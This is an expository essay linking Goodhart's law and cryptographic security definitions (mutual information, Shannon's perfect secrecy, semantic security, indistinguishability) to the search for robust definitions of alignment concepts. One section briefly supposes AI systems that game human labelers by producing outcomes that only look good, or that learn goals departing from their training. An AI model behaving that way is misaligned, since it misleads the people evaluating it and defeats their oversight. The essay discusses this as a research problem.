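# Cryptographic and information-theoretic security definitions as models for alignment concepts

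## Proxies, optimization pressure and the radio-leak example

A security definition in cryptography states mathematically what it means for a system to keep a secret. It specifies the kind of attacker, what the attacker can see and do, and what counts as a break. A system meets the definition only if every attacker of that kind fails, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has few such definitions. Its central terms, such as "goal", "human values" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's property of letting people correct it or shut it down), remain mostly informal.

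Some alignment researchers see cryptography and information theory as proof that better definitions of alignment concepts are possible. John Wentworth made this case most explicitly in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay on why alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents. His argument relies on one example, a device that leaks radio signals, and uses some terms from economics and information theory.

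### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Optimization pressure is how hard a person, market, training process or AI system searches for options that score well on a criterion. The pressure is very low when a buyer glances at three suppliers and takes the cheapest, and high when a training run adjusts billions of parameters to raise a single number.

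Wentworth illustrates how a proxy fails under optimization pressure with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was turning out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners then switched to total weight, and the factory moved to big, heavy nails that were closer to lumps of steel. Both measures were reasonable when the planners chose them, because in an ordinary factory more nails, or more tonnes of nails, means more useful nails. But the rewards led the managers to consider products that no ordinary factory makes, and for those products a higher count or weight no longer meant more useful nails.

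This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) retells this history and applies it to AI benchmarks. A benchmark score tracks a capability until developers train on data that contains the test items or tune a model toward its raters' tastes, after which the score increasingly reflects the tuning.

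*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V across a reference distribution of cases does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The correlation mostly reflects common cases, while a maximizer picks an extreme option that may well have been rare in the reference distribution. The paper adds that some proxies stay harmless and that more optimization does not always lower V. The result depends on the measure, the environment and the available choices.

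There is a simple condition under which a proxy does survive. Wentworth gave it in the discussion under his essay. Suppose the proxy u′ lies within ε of the true utility u for every available option. Let a be the option that maximizes u′ and b the option that maximizes u. Then

u(a) > u′(a) − ε ≥ u′(b) − ε > u(b) − 2ε,

so whoever optimizes the proxy loses less than 2ε, however hard they search. A Goodhart failure therefore needs a proxy that is accurate in one region and badly wrong in another region that the search can reach. Wentworth's way of putting it is that Goodhart problems concern generalization and not approximation.

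### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer can already guess the result fairly well, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once an observer knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

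I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The mutual information between X and Y is the same as that between Y and X, and it is never negative. It is zero exactly when p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values, which is the definition of independence.

Correlation is a much weaker measure of dependence. It is a rescaled version of the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average, so it measures only the linear relationship between two variables. Two variables have zero correlation whenever they are independent, but they can also have zero correlation when they depend on each other completely.

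### The leaking radio

Wentworth imagines engineers who worry that their secure electronic equipment leaks its internal signals by radio. They design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with any internal signal. A clever adversary later extracts information about the internal signals anyway, using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of fourth powers or of products of four signal values. Zero correlation was a proxy for zero leakage, and it failed. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information instead, the adversary could not have learned anything about the internal signals from the leak.

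The essay gives no figures, but a toy device is enough to check the claim. The device holds a secret bit S, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and emits a signal X:

- if S = 0, it sends +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each;
- if S = 1, it sends 0 with probability 1/2, and +√2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each.

| Average of | when S = 0 | when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| X² | 1 | 1 |
| X³ | 0 | 0 |
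| X⁴ | 1 | 2 |

The covariance of S and X is E[SX] − E[S]E[X] = 0 − ½·0 = 0, so the device passes the engineers' test. It would also pass stricter tests that compare the signal's power or skew under the two secrets, because the averages of X² and X³ agree too. The leak appears in the fourth row, where S and X⁴ have a correlation of 1/3.

The two sets of values do not overlap, so anyone who receives +1 or −1 knows that S = 0, and anyone who receives another value knows that S = 1. Therefore H(S|X) = 0, and the mutual information I(S;X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the whole secret and the largest value possible. Calculating from the entropy of X gives the same answer. X has an entropy of 2.25 bits, of which 1.25 bits remain on average for an observer who knows S, so I(S;X) = 2.25 − 1.25 = 1 bit.

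Without noise, the attacker needs only one reading to learn S. Real receivers pick up noise, so suppose each reading carries independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the device emits many signals under the same secret. One reading now reveals little about S. The averages of the readings, their squares and their cubes are still the same for both values of S, but the average fourth power is 10 when S = 0 and 11 when S = 1. An attacker who averages the fourth powers of 15,000 readings and guesses S = 1 if the result exceeds 10.5 will be right about 98 percent of the time.

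The engineers could redesign the signal so that the fourth moments match as well, but the attacker could then move on to the sixth. Different distributions can agree on any finite list of moments, so matching more moments never guarantees that the reading reveals nothing about S. Zero mutual information between S and X does guarantee this, because it requires X to have the same distribution whatever the value of S. The probability that S = 1, given any particular reading, is then still 1/2, and every guess based on the reading is right exactly half the time. This holds however the attacker arrives at the guess, including by methods nobody has thought of and with computers of any size. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with an equally long random key, meets this standard exactly, but a physical device can at best come close.

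In the nail factory, the pressure comes from the managers, who push the proxy upward. In the radio case, the engineers only satisfy their proxy as a design requirement, and the pressure comes from an outsider who searches for whatever the requirement failed to exclude. In both cases, the damage comes from the difference between the proxy and what it stood for.

### True names

Wentworth thinks the mutual information example shows it is "basically wrong" that everything is an imperfect proxy and nobody can ever escape Goodhart's law, an intuition he says many people have. He calls what the engineers needed a true name, which is a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended under strong optimization pressure.

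The example refutes "never", since one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence that any given concept has a true name, and Wentworth hedges about human values ("insofar as such a thing exists"). Leakage was also an unusually favorable case. The engineers wanted nobody to be able to infer the secret, which was already a claim about probabilities, so probability theory could capture it completely. The usefulness of a nail and human values are not already stated in terms of probabilities.

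Wentworth derives his list of wanted true names from a deliberately naive alignment scheme, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to produce the good ones. People sometimes label things "good" that only look good, so under enough pressure the system would build something like a Potemkin village, with an impressive exterior and perhaps nobody living there. A true name for human values would address this. So might a "pointer" to them, from which the right formulation could be generated automatically, or a substitute concept such as corrigibility. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a goal that matches them during training but departs from them elsewhere. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans use condoms to avoid having children. For this problem, Wentworth wants true names for "optimizer" and "goal",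 so that researchers could inspect a trained system for an optimizer aimed at the wrong thing. Looking for these true names soon leads to more basic concepts, including abstraction, counterfactuals and world models.

He admits that people sometimes solve such problems without the mathematics. Competitive markets and reputation produced decent nails long before economists formalized either, and the one-time pad looked secure before anyone could prove it. People might get lucky with alignment in the same way. But he replies that they also got markets and encryption wrong by accident, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, and that the alignment failures he describes would look fine at first. Not everyone in the field agrees that alignment needs definitions this strong.

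In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) take the view that Wentworth wants to refute. They argue that it is practically impossible to turn a developer's intent into a formal objective without loss. Even a perfect objective would not be enough, they say, because training never quite achieves it: the class of models is too limited, the data are finite and the search stops short of the optimum. Since nobody can predict where optimizing a proxy will start to harm the target, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems. The 2ε bound shows that error alone does not produce a collapse, so their argument also needs to show that the error becomes large somewhere the search can reach. They partly allow for this, since they claim that without a mathematical characterization of the gaps, nobody can tell the harmless ones from the ruinous ones.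 That is a fair description of the current situation, which is roughly what Wentworth hopes to change.

Mutual information also appears in this dispute, but the AI designer wants it to be high, whereas the radio engineers want it to be zero. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer with a true reward function r\* and an agent that maximizes a proxy r̂. They use I(r\*; r̂) to measure how much of the designer's preferences the proxy captures, and show that a k-bit message from the designer can convey at most k bits of this information. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent scored only on outcomes is safe only if I(r\*; r̂) is impractically high. Marklund and colleagues recommend constraining capability instead, which in their model can avert catastrophe and still produce something valuable. The result depends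 on preferences being too complex to write down. If r\* had a short description, such as a compact true name for human values, the designer could send all of it.

To recognize a true name, Wentworth suggests looking for a formulation that recurs across many instances of a concept, but his "acid test" is stricter. Researchers should show, both mathematically and empirically, that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. If a device leaks nothing, people expect that an eavesdropper cannot beat chance. Zero correlation fails the test because the toy device satisfies it and the eavesdropper is still right every time. The short proof above shows that zero mutual information passes. In the comments, Wentworth gave force as a physical example. The stretch of a spring is one way to measure force, but people are confident that it measures the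 right thing largely because the relation between force, mass and acceleration is very reliable.

Wentworth originally called a true name a sufficiently "precise" formulation, but changed the word to "robust" after a commenter questioned it. Zero correlation is as precise as zero mutual information. The commenter also doubted that robustness to optimization captures what a true name is, much as "it resists being pushed" does not define inertia. Wentworth largely agreed that robustness might be sufficient for a true name without being what makes it one. The program therefore has a test for candidate true names, but still lacks a mathematical definition of the concept.

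In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) looks for well-defined notions of "manipulation" and "respect for preferences" that would withstand specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. He refers readers to Wentworth's discussion as part of this search.

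## Perfect secrecy as zero mutual information

For most of its history, cryptography had no definition of secrecy that anyone could prove a cipher met. People trusted a cipher because it had too many keys to try or because it hid the patterns that codebreakers looked for. This confidence, called heuristic secrecy, rests on the failure of known attacks. The number of keys and even letter frequencies are both proxies for secrecy, and both failed in much the same way as zero correlation did for the radio engineers.

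### Ciphers that resisted the known attacks

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements, and there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Claude Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find the right one. Codebreakers use letter frequencies instead of trying keys one at a time. E is common in English and Q is rare, so E's replacement will usually be common in the ciphertext and Q's rare. Shannon estimated that counting the letters in a 200-letter ciphertext and sorting them into four frequency groups cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of about two trillion. A thirty-letter ciphertext nearly always has only one sensible reading.

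The Vigenère cipher, which dates from the sixteenth century, flattens the letter frequencies. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, writes a keyword repeatedly under the message and adds each pair of letters, returning to A after Z. In Shannon's example, the key GAH turns NOWISTHE into TODOSANE. The first O in the ciphertext stands for O and the second for I, so counting letters reveals little. The number of possible keys also grows without limit as the keyword gets longer. A random key of 19 letters allows more possibilities than simple substitution.

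In 1868, Lewis Carroll published a version of the cipher, in a text that Bibliomania reproduces, and declared it "impossible for any one, ignorant of the key-word, to decipher the message". At least two people had already broken the cipher. Plan 28's *Babbage as code breaker* (2013) recounts that John Thwaites, a Bristol dentist, claimed it as his own invention in 1854 and challenged the mathematician Charles Babbage to break it. Babbage did, but kept his method to himself. Friedrich Kasiski found the solution independently and published it in 1863.

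Kasiski's attack ignores letter frequencies at first and looks for repeated groups of letters. With the key GAH, the message THE MEN AND THE GUNS becomes

ZHLSEUGNKZHLMUUY.

The group ZHL appears twice, nine letters apart, because both copies of THE happened to line up with the same part of the key. If the repetition is not a coincidence, the key length must divide nine. A longer message has more repetitions, and the common divisors of their distances usually reveal the length. If the key has three letters, every third letter of the ciphertext has the same shift, so an attacker who knows the length can find each shift separately by counting letters. For a 19-letter key, the attacker then has 26 shifts to test at each of 19 positions, or 494 in total, instead of the 8 × 10²⁶ keys that made the cipher look safe.

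Shannon thought the weakness of many systems had been that their designers made them resist all the known methods of attack, and then somebody found a new one. According to lecture notes from the University of Mainz, known attacks provide plenty of necessary criteria for security but hardly any sufficient ones. In a passage that appears in MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*, Babbage observed that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that nobody else can decipher.

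### Shannon's definition

Shannon started from what the attacker knows rather than does. The sender draws a key K at random, independently of the message M, and combines the two into a ciphertext C. Anyone with the key can recover M from C. The attacker sees C and knows everything about the system except which key the sender drew. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because enemies eventually find out how a system works.

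Before the interception, the attacker gives each possible message m some probability P(m), called the prior. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes these probabilities:

P(m | c) = P(m) for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur.

Perfect secrecy has to hold for every prior, even when the attacker already knows a great deal about the message. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the message orders an attack at dawn remains 90 percent sure after intercepting the ciphertext.

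Bayes' theorem turns the definition into a condition that is easier to check. It states that

P(m | c) = P(m) · P(c | m) / P(c),

so the left side equals P(m) exactly when P(c | m) = P(c). A cipher is therefore perfectly secret exactly when every message produces the same distribution of ciphertexts. This depends only on the cipher and on how the sender draws keys, and nobody's beliefs about the message enter into it.

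Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(c) gives P(m, c) = P(m)P(c), which is statistical independence. Perfect secrecy for a given prior is therefore equivalent to I(M;C) = 0. Zero mutual information under a single prior may not show that a cipher is secure, however. If the attacker is already certain of the message, the mutual information is zero even without a cipher, because there is no uncertainty to remove. Lecture notes from Boston University therefore require the condition for every distribution of messages. Checking one prior is enough if it gives every message nonzero probability, because P(c | m) must then be the same for all messages, and that remains true under any other prior.

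### The one-time pad

The one-time pad meets this definition. To encrypt an n-bit message M, the sender makes an n-bit key K by tossing a fair coin n times, then computes the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K. The operation ⊕, or XOR, gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver computes C ⊕ K, which equals M because K ⊕ K is a string of zeros.

For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely k = m ⊕ c, and coin flips produce this key with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So P(c | m) = 2⁻ⁿ for every m and c, and the ciphertext has the same distribution for every message.

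Suppose the message has two bits, the attacker's prior is uneven, and the intercepted ciphertext is 10.

| Message | Prior | Key that turns it into 10 | Probability of this message and key | Probability after seeing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 11 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 00 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 01 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

The fourth column adds up to 1/4, and dividing each entry by 1/4 gives back the prior. An attacker who tries all four keys gets all four messages and has no way to tell which one the sender meant. Four keys are enough for perfect secrecy here, even though simple substitution can't protect a paragraph with its 4 × 10²⁶ keys.

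The proof needs every key to be equally likely, but a sender might break this condition as a precaution by never using the key 00, which leaves the message unchanged. An attacker who sees the ciphertext 10 could then rule out the message 10, and the probabilities of the other three messages would rise to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

In the alphabet version, the sender adds random letters to the message instead of random bits. Shannon named this system after the engineer Gilbert Vernam and described it as a Vigenère cipher whose random key never repeats. Kasiski's test, which relies on a repeating key, therefore fails against it. Every other test fails too, but showing this requires a separate proof.

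### Why no computation helps

Let A be anything that the attacker produces from the ciphertext. It could be a guess at the message, a ranking of all possible messages or a decision to move troops. The attacker may use coin tosses and any amount of computation, but A can depend on the message only through C. The data processing inequality then states that

I(M;A) ≤ I(M;C).

The proof compares what remains unknown about M in different situations:

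1. To someone who already has C, the result A adds nothing about M, because the attacker made it from C alone. So H(M|C,A) = H(M|C).
2. Learning more never increases uncertainty on average. Someone who knows both C and A is therefore at most as uncertain about M as someone who knows only A, so H(M|C,A) ≤ H(M|A).
3. Together these give H(M|C) ≤ H(M|A). Subtracting both sides from H(M) reverses the inequality and gives the result.

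The second step holds because mutual information is never negative. Shannon used the same argument to prove a special case, that enciphering a ciphertext a second time with an independent key cannot reduce the enemy's uncertainty about the message. The argument works equally well for any other kind of processing.

The inequality is what justifies the words "any adversary". Under perfect secrecy I(M;C) = 0, so I(M;A) = 0 too, and A is independent of the message however the attacker computed it. If A is a guess, the chance that it is right is

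Σ P(A = m) P(M = m),

which is an average of the prior probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them. In the two-bit example this is 1/2. The attacker could do equally well by always guessing 00 and never intercepting anything.

Real attackers also have other evidence, such as a captured letter or knowledge of the sender's habits. This evidence can change the prior a great deal, but the ciphertext still adds no information about the message, provided that the evidence reveals nothing about the key. An attacker who has photographed the pad, for example, can decrypt every message encrypted with it.

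The inequality is much less useful when I(M;C) is greater than zero, because it sets an upper limit on what the attacker can learn but does not show how hard it is to reach that limit. With a substitution cipher, for example, the ciphertext already contains information about the message, and counting letters only makes that information usable.

### How much key perfect secrecy needs

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. For any ciphertext that can occur, every message must have a key that encrypts it to that ciphertext. Otherwise, an attacker who saw the ciphertext could rule some messages out. Each message needs a different key, because if one key encrypted two messages to the same ciphertext, the receiver couldn't tell them apart.

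The version in bits starts from the attacker's uncertainty about the message:

H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|K,C) = H(K|C) ≤ H(K).

Given the ciphertext C, the message M and key K together are at least as uncertain as M alone, so H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|K,C). The term H(M|K,C) is zero because anyone with both the key and the ciphertext can decrypt. Seeing C cannot increase the average uncertainty about K, so H(M|C) ≤ H(K|C) ≤ H(K). Perfect secrecy requires H(M|C) = H(M), so H(K) ≥ H(M), meaning the key must have at least as much entropy as the message.

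The same steps give a minimum leak for shorter keys, I(M;C) ≥ H(M) − H(K). If someone encrypts a random 8,000,000-bit file with a 256-bit key, the ciphertext carries at least 7,999,744 bits of information about the file. Such ciphers can still be useful, but only against attackers with limited computing power.

Shannon used a Caesar cipher to show how secrecy is lost when a message is too long for its key. The cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, so it has only 26 keys, or 4.7 bits of key entropy. His secret text began with CREAS, from the middle of "increases". If the sender enciphers only one letter, the secrecy is perfect. After two letters of ciphertext, the attacker's remaining uncertainty was 3.2 bits, and after three it was 2.0. After four letters, only CREA and PERN were left, and PERN, the wrong one, had a probability of 63 percent until the fifth letter ruled it out.

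Compressing a message before encrypting it reduces the amount of key needed. Shannon estimated that English is about 50 percent redundant, so for long texts with known statistics, removing the redundancy cuts the key to about half the length. But the key's entropy can never be less than the message's, and the two parties must deliver the key by a route the enemy cannot intercept. Shannon therefore recommended perfect systems for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where there are very few possible messages, such as "yes" and "no".

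### Using a pad twice

Because keys are expensive, there is a temptation to reuse them. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same pad, the attacker can combine the ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

XORing two ciphertexts encrypted with the same key cancels out the key. With M₁ = 01, M₂ = 11 and K = 10, the ciphertexts are 11 and 01. Their XOR is 10, which is also the XOR of the two messages. This reduces the possible pairs of messages from 16 to four for the attacker.

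If both messages are in ordinary language, their XOR is usually enough to recover them. The attacker guesses that a likely word occurs at some point in the first message, and the XOR then gives the corresponding piece of the second. If that piece is gibberish, the guess was probably wrong. If it makes sense, the attacker extends it in both directions. This is much like breaking a cipher that uses a passage from a book as its key, and Shannon noted that such ciphers usually have a unique solution.

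The Soviet Union made this mistake during the Second World War. According to ClearanceJobs' *The Power of Counterintelligence* (2022), the KGB's cryptographic center printed duplicate keys on more than 35,000 pages. American codebreakers exploited the duplicates in a project later known as Venona, which covered some 2,900 Soviet intelligence messages sent between 1940 and 1948. Hatch's *Venona* (2022) suggests that the center did this probably because of wartime pressure, as German armies were approaching Moscow. The codebreakers could not always recover the text even when a page had been used twice, and the project ran from 1943 to 1980. But a US Department of Defense overview notes that they succeeded without supercomputers, captured pads or a stolen codebook. According to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), the CIA released the first translations in July 1995.

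Hatch adds that the Soviets had distributed the duplicate pages so cleverly that none of their own users could see the problem. It also helps explain why the problem was easy to miss that, even with a reused pad, I(M₁;C₁) = 0 and I(M₂;C₂) = 0, so each ciphertext alone is still perfectly secret. The leak appears only in the mutual information between the pair of messages and the pair of ciphertexts, which is exactly n bits for random n-bit messages. Venona does not contradict Shannon's theorem, because the theorem requires a fresh random key for everything the sender encrypts, and the Soviet system had stopped supplying one.

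### Why the definition is strong

Shannon argued that perfect secrecy is the right definition, not just a convenient one. If seeing the ciphertext never changes the enemy's probabilities for the messages, it can't change any action the enemy bases on it, so the condition is sufficient. If the probabilities do change for some message and some ciphertext, interception sometimes gives the enemy a reason to act differently, so the condition is also necessary. This argument comes close to meeting Wentworth's acid test for a true name, because it connects the formula to what people wanted from secrecy.

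The formula refers only to messages and ciphertexts, not to the attacker, so proving that a cipher satisfies it does not require a list of attacks, a choice of statistic or an estimate of the attacker's intelligence. Carroll could rule out only the methods he knew, but the proof for the one-time pad also rules out undiscovered methods, because any method would have to start from a ciphertext whose distribution is the same for every message.

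## Semantic security and indistinguishability

Shannon's bound makes perfect secrecy impractical for most uses. A 128-bit key can perfectly protect at most 128 bits of message, but Barak points out in the cryptography lecture notes *CS 127* that people use keys of that length for messages that can run to terabytes.

Every such cipher has a known attack. Suppose someone encrypts a random 129-bit message with a 128-bit key. An attacker who decrypts the ciphertext under every key gets at most 2¹²⁸ candidate messages, half of all possible messages. If the attacker has to pick out the true message from a pair, and the other one is random, the wrong message is missing from the candidates at least half the time. By guessing at random in the remaining cases, the attacker is right with a probability of at least 3/4. But a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than ten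 trillion years to try them all.

A natural step is therefore to consider only attackers with realistic computing power. This is not enough by itself, because an attacker can always try one random key, which is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and toss a coin if it is wrong. Barak puts the chance of success at about 1/2 + 2⁻¹²⁹, so a definition that allowed no gain over guessing would still rule out short keys.

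Dodis proves in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited* that a cipher with short keys can be secure only if the attacker's computing power is limited and some probability of failure is allowed. Checking whether the ciphertext equals one particular string c takes almost no computation. If no such check ever helps an attacker tell two messages apart, P(c | m) is the same for every message m, and the cipher is perfectly secret. If the attacker instead has unlimited computing power but the scheme may fail with probability ε, the number of keys must still be at least 1 − ε times the number of messages, so even a failure probability of one half saves only one bit of key.

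### Why hiding the whole message is not enough

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. Early systems used trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without secret information. Their designers argued that an eavesdropper could not recover the message from the ciphertext.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted a stronger guarantee than this. Their test case was a card game played over the telephone with encrypted cards. An opponent who learns the color of a hidden card ruins the game, even without identifying the card. Richard Lipton had already found that an existing scheme for such games leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards.

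A function can be very hard to reverse and still leak in this way. One such function encodes a number x as y = gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable base. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from y in general. But raising y to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p gives 1 if x is even and −1 if x is odd, so anyone who sees y can compute the last bit of x, however large p is. With p = 11 and g = 2, for example, x = 6 gives y = 9, and 9⁵ mod 11 is 1. x = 7 gives y = 7, and 7⁵ mod 11 is 10, which is the same as −1 modulo 11.

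Messages also have structure. A function that is hard to reverse on random numbers could be easy to reverse on English sentences, which make up a tiny fraction of all inputs. The difficulty of recovering a random message was a proxy for secrecy, but in these cases it can be high even though actual messages are not secret.

The problem is worst when there are only two possible messages. In the RSA system, the public key is a pair of numbers n and s, and the ciphertext of m is mˢ mod n. Suppose that n = 33, s = 3, and the sender encodes "no" as 2 and "yes" as 5. An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext 26 can encrypt both possibilities with the public key:

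- 2³ mod 33 = 8
- 5³ mod 33 = 26

The answer was "yes", and the eavesdropper learned this without reversing the function, so making n thousands of bits long would not help. The attack works against every public-key system in which a message always has the same ciphertext. Deterministic encryption with a secret key prevents outsiders from running this test, but they can still see when the same message is sent twice under the same key. Goldwasser and Micali concluded that encryption should involve coin tosses, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

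### Semantic security

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gave a definition of security that covers partial information. A cipher has semantic security if seeing a message's ciphertext barely helps an efficient adversary compute anything about the message.

They explained this by comparing two guessing games. In both, someone draws a message m from a distribution that the adversary knows, and the adversary has to guess f(m) for some function f. In one game the adversary sees nothing, so the best strategy is to name the most likely value of f(m). In the other, the adversary also sees an encryption of m. The cipher is secure if seeing the encryption barely improves the adversary's chance of winning.

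Suppose the messages 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, as in the one-time pad example. If f(m) is the first bit, an adversary who always answers 0 is right 75 percent of the time. If f(m) is whether the two bits are equal, an adversary who always answers "yes" is right 62.5 percent of the time. Seeing the ciphertext must not noticeably improve on these baselines. A definition that required the adversary to have almost no chance of computing f(m) would be too strict. Even the one-time pad would fail it, because an adversary can guess a bit correctly without seeing the ciphertext.

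A later and more general version of the definition compares the adversary with a second algorithm that never sees the ciphertext. For every efficient adversary A, there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every message distribution M, every function f and every function h,

Pr[A(public key, E(M), h(M)) = f(M)] ≤ Pr[A′(h(M)) = f(M)] + μ(n).

E(M) is the ciphertext, f(M) is what the adversary wants to know, and h(M) is prior knowledge about the message. For example, h(M) might be the first page of a letter and f(M) a name on the second page. Goldwasser and Micali needed no separate h, because prior knowledge about a message changes its distribution. Both algorithms also receive the length of the message, which semantic security does not hide, as Applebaum and Haitner (2017) point out in *Foundation of Cryptography*.

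The order of "every" and "there is" means that A′ may depend on A, but the same A′ must work for all message distributions, functions and prior knowledge.

The number n is the security parameter, usually the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The error μ(n) must be negligible, meaning that it eventually becomes smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It is smaller than 1/n¹⁰ for every n from 59 onward, and it eventually falls below 1/n¹⁰⁰ too. A polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible, so an efficient adversary who repeats an attack that has a negligible chance of working still has only a negligible chance of success.

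### Indistinguishability as a game

Goldwasser and Micali also gave a second definition, which they called polynomial security and cryptographers now usually call indistinguishability. It takes the form of a security game, a contest with fixed moves between a challenger, who runs the cipher honestly, and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and sends them to the challenger.
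2. The challenger generates a public key and a private key, and tosses a fair coin to get a bit b.
3. The challenger encrypts m_b and sends the ciphertext to the adversary, together with the public key.
4. The adversary answers with a bit b′, and wins if b′ = b.

Guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

Adv = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

The advantage is an absolute value because an adversary who is usually wrong could reverse its answers. Some texts instead use the difference between the probability that the adversary answers 1 when b = 1 and the probability that it answers 1 when b = 0, which is twice as large. A cipher has indistinguishable encryptions if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage.

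The messages must have equal length because a longer message generally produces a longer ciphertext, which could let the adversary tell them apart. The adversary may otherwise choose any messages, including ones that nobody is likely to send. The RSA eavesdropper wins this game every time, so its advantage is 1/2, the largest possible.

In Goldwasser and Micali's own version, the adversary sees the public key before choosing the messages. This is stricter, but it still allows some pairs of messages to have ciphertexts that are easy to tell apart, as long as no efficient adversary can find such a pair. For example, a scheme could use the two prime factors of a public number as its private key and leave a message unencrypted if it is one of those factors. An adversary could exploit this flaw only by submitting a factor, and anyone who knows one factor already has the private key.

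### Why the two definitions agree

A cipher that satisfies either definition also satisfies the other, although the two look quite different. Semantic security concerns any fact about any message, whereas the game has only two messages and one unknown bit.

Suppose first that a cipher fails the game: some adversary can tell m₀ from m₁ with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is not negligible. Let the message M be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability, and let f(M) be 0 for m₀ and 1 for m₁. Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess f(M) correctly with probability greater than 1/2. With the ciphertext, the adversary can guess it with probability 1/2 + ε, so the cipher is not semantically secure either.

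For the other direction, suppose that a cipher is not semantically secure. Some adversary A then beats every possible A′, including one that works as follows. It generates its own pair of keys, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, and runs A on the result. If A guesses f(M) more often from the real ciphertext than from the encrypted zeros, by some margin δ, then A must behave differently in the two cases. A player can use this difference to win the game:

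1. Averaged over all messages, the margin is δ, so for at least one message m it is δ or more. The player submits m and a string of zeros.
2. The player runs A on the challenger's ciphertext, along with the prior knowledge h(m).
3. If A outputs f(m), the player answers that the ciphertext contains m. Otherwise, the player answers that it contains zeros.

The player wins with probability

1/2 + ½ (Pr[A outputs f(m) when it sees E(m)] − Pr[A outputs f(m) when it sees E(zeros)]),

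which is at least 1/2 + δ/2. So if no efficient player can win the game with a noticeable advantage, no efficient adversary can learn a noticeable amount about f(M).

The player never has to compute f. Since m is fixed, f(m) is a single string that the proof can write into the player's program in advance. Goldwasser and Micali's model allows this because it represents an adversary as a family of circuits, one for each key length, and a circuit can contain any fixed string of reasonable length.

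Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1984 that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1988), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, showed that the two definitions are equivalent to each other and to a third by Andrew Yao. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, shortened the proof to about a page and tightened its bound. The original proof turned an adversary with a margin of δ into a player with an advantage of roughly δ², whereas theirs only halves the margin. A margin of 2⁻²⁰ therefore gives an advantage of 2⁻²¹ instead of about 2⁻⁴⁰.

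Semantic security is close to what people mean by secrecy, but proving it directly would require an argument about every distribution and every function at once. Indistinguishability is much easier to prove, although it isn't obvious why someone who wants to hide a diagnosis should care about a game with two chosen messages. Because the two definitions are equivalent, cryptographers can prove that a scheme satisfies indistinguishability and conclude that it is also semantically secure.

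The agreement between these definitions is also evidence that the concept is sound. Wentworth suggested looking for true names among formulations that recur in many places, and these definitions classify the same ciphers as secure despite their different starting points. But they all assume Goldwasser and Micali's adversary, a "passive line-tapper" who only listens and computes. None of them covers an attacker who can get other ciphertexts decrypted, and their agreement could not have revealed this gap.

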